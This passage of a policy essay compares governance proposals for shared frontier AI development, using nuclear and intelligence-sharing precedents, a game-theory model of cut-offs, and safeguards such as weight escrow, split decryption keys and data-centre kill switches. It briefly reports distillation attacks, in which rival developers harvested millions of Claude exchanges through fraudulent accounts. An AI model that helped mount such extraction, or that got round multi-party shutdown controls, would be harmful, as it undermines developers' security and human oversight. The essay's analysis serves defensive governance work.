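The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 and Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test that November changed American minds. The next summer, Congress amended the law to allow exchanges of weapons data with allies that had made substantial progress of their own, a condition only Britain met. Sputnik probably explains the timing better than the British test does, but Britain would not have met the condition without its own bomb. That bomb came from an expensive duplicate programme that the cut-off had pushed Britain into.

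The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. At a meeting that August, the Americans described nine of their weapon designs and the British described seven. John Corner, a British weapons scientist, estimated that Britain had gained two years' worth of knowledge.

Under the Mutual Defense Agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom, each country shares something only if it judges that doing so will help its own defence and won't create an unreasonable security risk (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959). Either government can therefore withhold a particular item without ending the agreement. Transfers of nuclear materials and equipment had an end date until a July 2024 amendment removed it, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

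The agreement that brought the dual-key Thor missiles to Britain had a more conventional exit clause. It ran for at least five years, after which either government could end it with six months' notice (FCDO, 1958). That was easier to plan around than the Hyde Park promise. A government that can leave on known terms also has less reason to deny that it made the agreement.

Britain also became more dependent on the United States after 1958, using American designs in its warheads and American enriched uranium in its submarines. The agreement's long life shows that such an exchange can last, but Britain would probably find it harder to replace what it lost in a second cut-off than in the first.

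### New Zealand and Ukraine

In 1985, the United States cut off much of the intelligence it supplied to New Zealand, which had refused a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan that February. New Zealand had banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships, and Washington would neither confirm nor deny that the Buchanan carried nuclear weapons. The United States also stopped joint exercises, and in August 1986 it suspended its commitment to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, their pact with Australia.

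New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes and continued to collect signals intelligence for the group. Australia kept sharing its own intelligence with New Zealand, but needed American consent to pass on American material. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, full intelligence cooperation resumed in August 2009, 24 years after the break. New Zealand still had the ban that caused the break, so the pressure had failed.

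The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky had quarrelled in the Oval Office on 28 February. The United States suspended military aid on 3 March and confirmed on 5 March that it had stopped sharing intelligence. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a US government service that supplied commercial satellite images. Ukraine lost access to a private company's images because it received them through the American government. The United States resumed military aid and intelligence sharing on 11 March, when Ukraine agreed to a proposed 30-day ceasefire.

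That month, Russian troops recaptured much of the territory Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. Their offensive was already under way, so it is hard to say how much the missing intelligence contributed. The two suspensions had different results because New Zealand was at peace and could wait, whereas Ukraine needed warnings and targets every day and couldn't quickly replace them.

### When fear of a breakdown is enough

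None of these arrangements had a court that could force the supplier to resume supply. A partner's main protection was the supplier's own interest in keeping the exchange going. Game theory can specify when that interest is strong enough to prevent a cutoff.

Suppose two parties deal with each other in repeated rounds. In each round, a party receives one of these payoffs:

- **R** if both cooperate.
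- **T** if it cheats while the other cooperates.
- **P** after cooperation has broken down on both sides.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Each party multiplies payoffs in the next round by a weight, δ, between 0 and 1, so if δ is 0.8, a payoff in the next round is worth 80 per cent of the same payoff now. Both parties cooperate until one cheats, then neither cooperates again.

A party that always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. A party that cheats gets T once and then P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good if:

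δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a party that cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation can last if both parties value the next round at least 2/4, or 0.5, as much as the present one. If cheating yields 9 instead of 5, the immediate gain is 6 and this threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75. A party may therefore keep an agreement for years while results are ordinary, then break it over one exceptional discovery.

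The threshold also rises when a party can manage well alone. If T stays at 5 and R at 3 but P rises to 2.5, the threshold becomes 0.8. If P reaches 3, a party that values the future any less than the present will cheat. The United States was close to this position in 1942, when Stimson saw little to gain from British help. Britain's P was much lower because the country could hardly afford a wartime bomb project. Both parties have to satisfy the condition, so the weaker partner can satisfy it easily and still lose the exchange.

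The weight a government gives to future rounds depends partly on how likely the agreement is to last. Suppose a government values the next round at 0.9 times the current one, but there is a 20 per cent chance that an election will bring in a government that cancels the agreement. The effective weight is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, which is enough to deter cheating when cheating yields 5 but not when it yields 9.

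The simple model assumes that each side notices cheating at once. If one side cheats and collects T for two rounds before the other reacts, δ² must reach the threshold, so the required δ in the first example rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Slow detection matters for intelligence partners and AI developers, who may withhold results for years without anyone noticing.

The formula also assumes that payoffs never change. A developer that copies a rival's training method can keep profiting from it after cooperation breaks down, and may get so far ahead that it no longer needs the rival. Cheating then brings a lasting gain, so the formula understates the temptation to cheat.

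The model's other large omission is politics inside each party. Roosevelt made the nuclear promise, and Congress broke it without knowing it existed. The model cannot represent a developer that wants to serve a customer when its government forbids it. Also, not every cut-off is cheating, since a supplier may have good evidence that a partner is leaking.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to cheat, each does best by cheating first. Real partners can also forgive, as the United States eventually forgave New Zealand. A threat to end cooperation forever is less believable when carrying it out would hurt both sides.

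### Safeguards for users of an AI model

A party with only hosted access is in a weaker position than Britain was in 1947. British scientists still knew how to do much of the work, but someone who has only sent queries to a model hasn't learned how to build one. Contracts and technical measures can reduce the damage from a cut-off, but each also makes it harder for the supplier to stop a thief or a dangerous user.

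| Safeguard | What it protects against | Theft or misuse risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | A sudden loss of access | A hostile user keeps access for longer and can collect the model's answers to train a copy |
| Weights in escrow | The supplier's collapse or refusal to continue | The store becomes another target, and the supplier loses control once the recipient has the weights |
| Copies or computing sites in several countries | A shutdown by one government, or a local failure | Thieves have more places to attack, and a host government can seize its site |
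| Split authorisation | One party starting or stopping the model alone | Depends on the rule; if a shutdown needs several parties, misuse can continue while they argue |

**Notice periods** are the least burdensome of these. A reasonable notice period is as long as the user needs to find a replacement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a treaty limiting AI model training. It recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 existing agreements it examined, so fairly short by diplomatic standards. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years.

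Four months might be enough to build a data centre, but a partner government would have little use for one without a model to run on it. Norland's government would also have to sign the agreement. Otherwise it could order an immediate cut-off, as the American government did in June 2026, regardless of what Alder had promised Westmark.

Norland would be very unlikely to sign without an exception for emergencies, and it might then call almost anything an emergency. The parties could narrow the exception by requiring written reasons and letting Westmark keep enough access to finish work on its hospitals. They could also freeze Westmark's share during the notice period, so that it can't run as many queries as possible before the cutoff. Westmark should be able to keep the lists of flaws it has already received even if it loses access, because the flaws are more dangerous to it if only others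 know about them.

**Escrow** means leaving the weights with a neutral holder, who hands them over if an agreed event occurs. Software companies have long used it to reassure customers who fear that a supplier will go bankrupt. The parties would need a trigger that an outsider can check, such as 30 days without service. A supplier could still avoid that trigger by restoring the service for an hour on the twenty-ninth day.

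If the escrow holder is in Norland, Norland's government can forbid it to release the weights. The weights also become outdated, so the supplier would have to deposit each new version. The recipient would need enough processors and skilled engineers to run the model, so escrow would help Birch, which has data centres, far more than it would help a small ministry. But releasing the weights to Birch would end Alder's control over how Birch uses the model.

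**Copies in several countries** avoid the wait for a handover, because each site can continue when another shuts down. But Norland could still order Alder to disable a site in Westmark remotely, unless Westmark's own staff controlled it. If they did, they could also use the model in ways Alder had forbidden. American officials faced this problem with uranium in 1947, when one of their aims was to limit the amount stored in Britain to what current projects could use.

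Keeping extra copies of the weights makes theft much more likely. If each site has a 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a year, and the sites' risks are independent, five sites have a 23 per cent chance of at least one theft. Even one theft matters because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Sites that contain only processors, with the weights loaded when needed, would be safer but would depend on whoever supplies the weights.

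Excluding countries also creates a risk of theft. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) warns that states outside a dominant AI project might steal its weights or even attack it, and suggests offering them major benefits and credible reassurances. A former partner would have a similar motive, and its engineers might know where the weights are kept. The paper also favours governing such a project under a temporary arrangement, with a binding commitment to renegotiate. If the renegotiation date is known, each party can prepare for a possible end to the arrangement, but a party that expects to leave could also use that time to prepare a theft.

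**Split authorisation** divides control of the model among different parties. It can make a cut-off easier or harder, depending on what the parties must agree on. If Alder and Westmark must both approve each use, as with a dual key, either can stop the model. This guards against misuse but gives Norland another way to cut Westmark off. Preventing a cut-off would require the model to keep running unless both agreed to stop it, but Westmark could then block a shutdown after its own account had been hijacked.

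A threshold scheme is a compromise between protecting the weights from theft and keeping them accessible. Cryptographers can divide the key to an encrypted copy of the weights among five custodians so that any three can rebuild it, while two learn nothing useful. If each custodian again has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing its part to thieves, the thieves have about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting at least three parts. If two custodians refuse or can't be reached, the other three can still rebuild the key.

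However, the mathematics protects only the stored copy. To run the model, someone has to decrypt the weights, and an attacker who controls the machine where this happens may be able to take them all. To keep control of a running model, the parties would need chips that stop working without regular approval from several of them. The custodians could then end a former partner's use of a copy it already holds, which would expose the partner to a cut-off again, though three custodians would have to agree to it. Finke notes proposals for states to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but his own plan assumes that they won't have this ability.

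## Governance models proposed for frontier AI

In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill published a plan for a group of democracies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Split keys and data centres in several countries, which can protect a user against a cut-off, are central to the plan. Other writers propose putting the United States openly in charge, selling shares in a company to investors everywhere, or having smaller countries build models without the Americans. Some would leave the developers separate and share only what they produce or what they know about threats.

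### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill calls his project "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium whose members voted by share. His terms and a draft treaty are in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries, which already have procedures for sharing secrets, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry can't easily do without. Companies and other countries could buy in later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan, home of the leading chip manufacturer TSMC, off the list of founders because he hopes China will join as an ordinary member. He concedes that this membership is unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to keep one country from deciding everything.

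Founders pay for their equity, meaning their share of ownership, and votes follow equity:

| Holder | Equity | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing", which obey the limits on AI training | 10%, reserved for them | Unclear |
| Later members and investors | 23%, sold in stages | Countries can; companies and individuals can't |

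Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, and everyone else would have zero power on the Banzhaf index. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include what values and limits to train into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to publish its weights. The draft treaty adds choosing the contractor, refusing a new member and amending the treaty. In his main text, MacAskill also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree.

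His draft treaty omits that second condition, which could matter a great deal. If every share carries a vote, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds, nearly everything the other eight founders hold. But shares bought by companies carry no votes. If companies buy the whole 23 per cent, only 77 points remain, and the American 52 make up 67.5 per cent of those. The United States could then make every major decision alone, including rewriting the treaty. Restoring the founders' condition would prevent this, and so would counting the non-voting shares as votes against.

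Members also promise not to compete with the project. Under Forethought's draft treaty, they may not use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model unless the project approves and can verify that the model won't learn to automate much of AI research. The project could change this limit later. Non-member countries that respect the limit get restricted access to the project's models at a low price, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that break the limit lose all AI-related trade.

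Several terms guard against an American takeover. Half the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt them. The leaders of all nine would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill doesn't specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, New Zealand, for example, could halt the project over a trade dispute, whereas if all nine had to agree, the United States could keep its data centres running by refusing.

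MacAskill accepts a monopoly because a developer with no close rival could slow down when the technology became dangerous, and he thinks even pauses of a few months could be very valuable. He also thinks a coalition is less likely than a single country to turn AGI into a tool of dictatorship, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. The United States would gain foreign money and engineers, and priority access to the best chips. The money matters because Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. For a run of that size, the American share would be $520 billion and the other founders' $150 billion. If countries in good standing receive their reserved 10 per cent free, somebody would also have to cover that share.

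The checks on American power are also the most likely reason the United States would refuse. A government that can afford to build AGI alone has little reason to let eight others switch off its data centres. A milder version would give each founder its own processors, which only that founder could destroy. MacAskill also argues that allies could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, and that these threats would be more believable if governments thought AGI was close. He adds that the United States would give up little, since it would still control most of what happens. This makes American consent more plausible, but it also means the other founders would pay $150 billion for a say in a short list of decisions. MacAskill holds the whole view tentatively and has become more hesitant since he first wrote it.

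The draft treaty, like the Quebec Agreement, has no withdrawal clause, so it is unclear whether a founder that leaves keeps its equity or its part of the key. If four founders left with their parts, the remaining five could not decrypt the weights. The treaty is an interim arrangement, which the members must replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

### An American project with allied partners

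MacAskill gives the United States most of the control, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would give it all of the control. He proposes a partnership in which the US government, its allies and leading Western companies train frontier models together. The allies would be liberal democracies in Europe, East Asia and the Five Eyes, including Taiwan. Belfield excludes China because he considers the risk of espionage too high. The companies could include the chip firms NVIDIA, ASML and TSMC and developers such as Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

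His model for dividing the benefits is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies. Those partners fall into three tiers, which reflect how much each country paid, how much technology it receives, which contracts its firms can bid for and how early it gets its aircraft. In the AI project, the United States would likewise have first access and gain the most.

Allies could query the finished model on the project's own servers, or the project could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. He also proposes an international AI agency, whose inspectors would check that licensees did not copy the model or train it to do dangerous things.

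He considers three ways of sharing decisions: consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contribution, as at the World Bank. All three risk deadlock or the US being outvoted, so he expects the US government to decide after notifying and consulting the others. The allies would have "voice" and "exit", meaning they could object or leave.

An ally that leaves can't take its money out of data centres on American soil, and Belfield doesn't settle whether it could keep a licensed copy of the weights. Its threat to leave is therefore strongest before the next payment. Under Belfield's timetable, the partners would begin with a pilot and then decide every one to two years whether to fund a larger computing cluster. Each decision would give the allies a chance to bargain, even without a vote.

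The allies also have things the United States needs, including ASML's machines in the Netherlands, TSMC's factories in Taiwan and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. They could combine these in a project of their own. Belfield calls this very much a second-best alternative and doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American military protection for it.

He supports his case by ranking a private project, an American national project and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse. It comes second to the national project on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and the top mark for legitimacy is generous because the allies pay but have no vote.

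Belfield acknowledges the main drawbacks. The partnership could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, which would concentrate power and leave less room for different approaches. It would also be more bureaucratic than a company, and the F-35 became notorious for delays and extra costs. He replies that rising costs are already pushing all but a few giant companies out of frontier training, and that Congress and the courts would need strong powers to supervise the project. His point about cost is fair, but four companies can at least compete with each other, while a single project would rely on supervision by the same government that runs it.

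### Shares that anyone can buy

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes a model that would not need a treaty at the start. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI, and governments, pension funds and private investors worldwide would buy their shares. Much of this is already possible, since anyone can buy stock in Alphabet or Meta. The proposal is partly an argument against nationalising the developers. Bostrom has written that he doesn't hold the idea with very high conviction, but wants it worked out so that people can compare it with others.

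Admission would depend on investment, and even governments that the United States regards as rivals could invest, up to perhaps 20 per cent for each country. Voting power would be more restricted. In the proposal's illustration, class A shares carry one vote each and are open to everyone, while class B shares carry 10 votes and class C shares 1,000. Only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy class B and C shares, and founders and other key parties might receive the class C shares.

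If the company issued 900 A shares, 90 B shares and 10 C shares, the owners of the C shares would get 1 per cent of the profits but 85 per cent of the votes (10,000 of 11,800). A limit on how many shares one country may own would therefore do little to limit its power, unless the limit also applied to votes.

The shares carry no right to use the model. The company chooses its customers, and the host government can forbid a sale or a product. Bostrom expects that Washington might restrict exports of the best systems, and that China would then continue its own projects. A foreign investor could therefore earn money from a model that its own government can't use. Under the American order of June 2026, a foreign shareholder in Anthropic would have kept the shares but lost access to the model.

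The company and the government could each block a use of the AI, which Bostrom sees as a kind of dual veto. Foreign investors would still need protection against the government, which might be tempted to seize an immensely valuable company. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company could also put data centres abroad and give keys to several countries, so that its machines run only while enough of those countries keep sending signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed messages from at least four, any six countries could stop the machines by withholding their messages, but five could not. This scheme is more precise than MacAskill's kill switches, though an American government might dislike it just as much.

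Bostrom mainly argues that property and company law already exist and have held up well under pressure, while a new international body would be untested. Treaties also take time, and AI might advance too quickly for them. Rich and influential people in many countries would own shares and so have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. He doubts that today's developers would welcome an "Intelsat for AGI", because they would rather run their own projects than do contract work, and he adds that many governments might struggle to pay for it. But he grants that some countries might prefer it, because a joint government project may look more legitimate than a foreign company, and an American company's profits would be subject to American tax.

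An obvious objection is that the poor can't buy shares, while founders and early investors would become enormously rich. Bostrom responds by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates the coefficient for the world's stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have a coefficient of about 0.96, since Americans are only 4.2 per cent of the world's population. By this measure his model is slightly less unequal than nationalisation, but both figures are close to the maximum. Ordinary taxes on the company and its shareholders would spread the gains further, and charities or governments could hold shares for people who can't afford them.

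Leaving is easier than under any of the other plans, because an investor only has to sell. But if the US government threatened to take over the company, the price would fall, because many foreign owners would want to sell at once and few people would want to buy.

### An Airbus for middle powers

Countries that expect little from an American-led project could combine their own efforts. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom form a "Public AI Company" modelled on Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. Each country would put forward an organisation with strong political backing and real ability in at least one part of the work. This organisation could be a private company such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public laboratory such as Japan's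 RIKEN.

The members would train base models together, share processors and experts, and sell access under a common brand. Each would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in its own data centres, much as national airlines own and fly the aircraft that Airbus builds. Each member would therefore have a copy that no foreign government could easily switch off. Tan and colleagues want the joint company's managers to follow customers' needs instead of political favour, but leave open whether the members should merge, form a cooperative or keep much of their autonomy in a federation.

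Tan and colleagues also reject permanent national quotas for contributions, which politicians could use to steer work towards domestic companies. Members would specialise in what they do best, and the division of labour could change. This is sensible industrial policy, but it gives treasuries little certainty. A country that lends its supercomputer to the project would want to know how many hours of computing time its own researchers would get in return. Tan and colleagues call for milestones and an orderly shutdown of the whole company if it fails, but set no terms for a single member that leaves.

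Proponents of pooling AI development across countries argue that each country is too small to compete alone with the leading American and Chinese laboratories, even with a $30 million public model or a $500 million data centre. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent of the French market in July 2025, while ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world market. The proponents also argue that private companies won't combine on their own and that public laboratories are poor at making products people want. They suggest that governments could bring companies and public laboratories together, starting with a team of ten people working for three months with about $150,000 worth of computing.

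Even their combined budgets may be too small to reach the frontier. The first product would not be a frontier model, since Tan and colleagues would begin by building demand for existing open models. A ministry that wants something like Mythos to inspect its software would still have to ask the Americans for access. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that members of a similar partnership concentrate on research that doesn't require matching others' scale, and serve industries that need reliable AI under strong data protection. That might be profitable, but it would bring them to the frontier only if the research succeeded.

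In a version of the idea published two months later in the Taipei Times (2025), the joint laboratory would give away its base models as public infrastructure. This would help poor countries and settle most questions about admission and exit, because nobody could be shut out. It would also weaken the reason to pay, since a government could let others fund the project and still download the models. Paying members would need something that others don't get, such as earlier access or a say in what the laboratory trains next.

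### Subsidised access and computing power

Richer countries can help others without developing anything jointly, by paying for access to models or for the processors to run them. The best-known early proposal was the Frontier AI Collaborative of 2023, an international public-private partnership that would spread access to advanced AI. It was modeled on Gavi, the alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries. Its proposers saw open questions about whether it would work, and the idea predates the restricted releases of 2026.

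The newer plans contain similar promises. Under MacAskill's plan, countries in good standing would share 10 per cent of the project's equity, with half divided equally and half by population. If there were 150 such countries, one with 2 per cent of their combined population would get 0.03 per cent of the project from the first half and 0.1 per cent from the second. On a profit of $1 trillion a year, that would be about $1.3 billion. The country could also buy restricted access to the models, but Forethought doesn't specify how much.

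A discount may not help when capacity is short. If other customers have already taken all 100 of the searches that Alder and Birch can run, a Westmark hospital with a half-price voucher still can't buy one. Reserving ten searches for it would help even at full price. A subsidy for processors offers more independence, because the recipient chooses what to run on them. But the recipient also needs a model, engineers and electricity, and may need an export licence.

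A country with only hosted access remains dependent on the supplier. Trading for that access would be safer than receiving it as a gift, because the supplier would also lose something by ending the arrangement. Belfield compares this to biodiversity agreements, under which poorer countries provide genetic resources in return for a share of the benefits. For AI access, they might offer training data or help prevent AI misuse on their territory. He adds that nobody has yet worked out how much bargaining power they would have.

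### A coalition for defence

Governments could also leave the models with their developers and share the work of defending against them. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), including former Google head Eric Schmidt, propose a coalition to do this in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*. It would assess what hostile states and criminals might do with the most advanced AI, and the possibility that developers lose control of a model. It would also develop countermeasures and help societies prepare, without assuming that AGI is near.

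Zelikow and colleagues would admit only countries that are "ready, willing, and able". They envisage a small defence coalition at the centre, then a larger circle of producers, suppliers and government AI safety institutes, and beyond that the wider international community. At least one government institution would lead the most sensitive tests. Its staff would work both inside and outside the AI companies and would have to protect the companies' intellectual property.

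They argue that even good product tests don't cover everything a defender needs to know. A hostile state may build a weapon with methods that no Western company uses. Governments also have intelligence that companies lack, so the coalition may need to combine secret data with commercial models, for instance by further training a model on classified records of past attacks.

That would bring back the problem of originator control. If Britain supplied some of those records, the model might reveal them in its answers, and Britain would want a say before Japan could use the model. Britain could remove a sensitive paragraph from a written report, but removing a secret from a trained model is much harder.

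Zelikow and colleagues praised the agreement between the American and British safety institutes, which were already testing unreleased models together in 2024. The dispute over the British institute's access in autumn 2026 suggests that even the closest ally depends on American consent. A coalition would need written rules about who tests first and how long the others have to wait.

### Sharing control in order to stop

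The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft agreement in November 2025 with the opposite aim of halting AI development until it can continue safely. MIRI's researchers fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition carrying out the halt. Belfield would exclude China because it might steal the technology, but MIRI's proposal needs China because a halt would achieve little if one of the two leading powers ignored it.

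The members would share control of AI development by limiting the computing that anyone may use for training, tracking AI chips, verifying what the chips are doing and banning research that leads towards superintelligence. Each would give up the freedom to train and gain some ability to check the others. Nobody would receive a share of any new frontier capability, although people could keep using today's safer applications.

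A country that cheated in secret might gain a permanent lead, so fear that the agreement would collapse may not be enough to deter it. MIRI proposes verification strict enough to catch a violator early. This looks feasible while frontier training needs enormous numbers of chips, but MIRI's researchers acknowledge that it would become harder if someone found a way to train powerful models with far fewer. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. A country that left the agreement could resume training with the engineers and chips it still had, so the others would depend on early warning.

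### What happens to the companies that already compete

| Proposal | Admission | Shares | Control over use | Exit | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others buy in | By equity, with 52% for the United States | The United States alone on most matters; two-thirds on major ones | No withdrawal clause; new terms within five years of AGI or by 2045 | What developers get if they don't win the contract |
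| US-led allied partnership | US allies and Western companies | Tiers, with the United States first | The United States, after consulting | Allies can withdraw | What a departing ally keeps, and how companies split the profits |
| Open global investment | Anyone who can buy shares, up to a national limit | Profits by shareholding; no right to use the model | The company and its host government can each stop a use | Sell the shares | How to price a rival that the government is holding back |
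| Airbus for AI | National organisations, starting with a few laboratories | No permanent quotas | Each member runs its own version | Orderly shutdown of the whole company | How to value a private company against a public laboratory |
| Subsidised access or computing | Countries that meet the supplier's test | What the supplier funds or reserves | The supplier, unless the recipient runs its own machines | The supplier can stop | What recipients can offer in return |
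| Coalition defence | Countries that are ready, willing and able | Findings about threats, and countermeasures | Governments lead the tests; companies keep their intellectual property | Companies still have their own models | Who may use a model trained on one ally's secrets |
| US–China halt | The United States, China and countries that join them | No new frontier capability for anyone | Joint limits, which members verify | A country that leaves could resume training | How to judge that development is safe again |

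The plans for joint development are vaguest about the companies that would have to give up their own projects. Under MacAskill's plan, the joint project would hire one or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The project would own the resulting models, and transferring ownership to a company would be a major decision. A hired company would therefore exchange its own frontier business for a contract. Companies that were not hired would need the project's approval to continue their most advanced training. They could buy shares like any other investor, but Forethought offers them no further compensation.

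Belfield proposes using the supply of chips to draw rivals into the partnership. Manufacturers would sell the newest processors to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else, leaving other companies a generation behind. He stresses that this is not a ban, because a company outside could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's. For a developer whose customers pay for the best model available, however, it would differ little from a ban. He insists that companies must be able to profit from frontier AI, because they would otherwise resist and buying them at market prices would cost trillions of dollars. He leaves negotiators to decide how Google and OpenAI should divide the income from a model that replaces both of theirs.

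In the single-company version of his proposal, Bostrom would let the company buy its competitors, with a waiver from antitrust law. This is the clearest form of compensation in any of the plans, but the government that grants the waiver might also be driving down the competitors' value. Suppose a country, Norland, backs one company, Alder, whose competitor Birch is worth $40 billion. If Norland persuades its allies to cut off Birch's supply of chips, Birch's value might fall to $15 billion before Alder makes an offer. Birch's owners would want an independent valuation from before the restrictions. Bostrom's version with several companies avoids this problem by leaving the competitors as they are, but then none of them can slow down without falling behind.

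The Public AI Company would face a smaller version of this dispute. Mistral and Cohere have private investors, who would expect shares in return for the companies' models and customers. A public laboratory may bring a supercomputer worth more than either company's machines, but the laboratory has no share price and its government may not be allowed to sell it. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing the legal structure once the first members are known, so the members would be negotiating the value of each contribution while already building the product.

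## Where the historical analogies fail

The plans for joint AI projects borrow their rules from older collaborations. MacAskill modeled his weighted votes on a satellite consortium, Belfield his tiers on a fighter aircraft program, and Tan and colleagues their company on Airbus. Critics often reply that AI is too different from these for the comparisons to be useful.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) offers the best defence of applying nuclear history to AI. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and finds that many use the comparison in ways that don't require a close match. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, some treat failures as warnings, and others cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have taken radical ideas seriously before.

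This defence works for concepts and warnings, but a government that signs an agreement needs the borrowed rule to work again. A precedent can supply such a rule without matching AI in every respect, as long as whatever made people follow it is still present. For example, the third-party rule in intelligence works while the receiver wants more deliveries, whether of decoded messages or something else. Each historical case also happened only once, as Hatz notes, so it is often hard to tell which condition mattered.

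Forethought prefers Intelsat as a model but lists four ways in which AGI differs from satellites. AGI would bring larger benefits and have more important military uses, governments have been less involved in developing it, and the United States depends more on its allies. Forethought thinks that none of these differences undermines the model and that some make it more suitable.

Its reply on the size of the benefits is that a small fraction of an enormous gain is still worth having, so allies should be more willing to join on American terms. This is a plausible reason for allies to join, but it does little to show that they would stay. In the repeated game of the previous section, multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the threshold for cooperation unchanged. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain if the payoff for going it alone grows faster than the payoff for sharing, which might happen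 with AGI.

### Weights can be copied

A government can recall a battalion it has lent, but a developer that withdraws from an agreement doesn't get back its partner's copy of the model weights. This difference weakens the command precedents most. Red cards and national caveats worked because troops obeyed their own officers, and the American key to the Thor missiles was an effective safeguard because an American officer held it. A developer has no equivalent officer controlling its partner's copy of the model.

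Historical rules for dividing capacity apply better to AI, because a processor, like a satellite channel, can serve only a limited number of users at once. Intelsat divided channels, and the Space Station partners divided power and crew time.

Intelligence sharing is the closest analogy, because a decoded message, like a model, can be copied any number of times. The third-party rule, which bars recipients from passing intelligence on without the originator's consent, never depended on recipients returning the material. But a leaked model does much more harm than a leaked message, because whoever holds it can keep using it to answer new questions, while a message answers only one.

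Hatz notes that releasing model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. In reply to the general complaint that AI is intangible, Belfield points out that training needs physical resources. If trends continue, he expects the largest training runs of 2030 to need 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips. Many steps in the supply chain for those chips have only one to three companies, whereas export-controlled nuclear goods have 6 to 59 makers each. This is a good reason to think that governments could monitor who trains a frontier model. Such monitoring would be less help to a developer that has already handed over a model, because running a model takes far fewer machines than training one.

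### Access changes the race

Giving a rival developer access to a frontier model helps it build its next model, whereas giving an ally American tanks in 1942 didn't provide it with a tank factory. The rival's engineers can use the model to write code, and they can use its answers as training data.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is as many as a busy programmer might generate, so a cap on each account's use would probably not have stopped the collection.

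Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillation campaigns harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. If the cut applied evenly to 16 million exchanges, between 160,000 and 1.6 million would still get through. All these figures come from Anthropic itself.

China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article adds that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts, which makes the practice hard to stop entirely. Developers outside China also learn from rivals' models. The article relays a report that Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on early data from other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

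This difference weakens every rule that allocates by need or use. The wartime boards could send Britain more trucks without helping it overtake American industry. But if Alder gives Birch more searches because Birch's customers need them, it may also help Birch win those customers next year.

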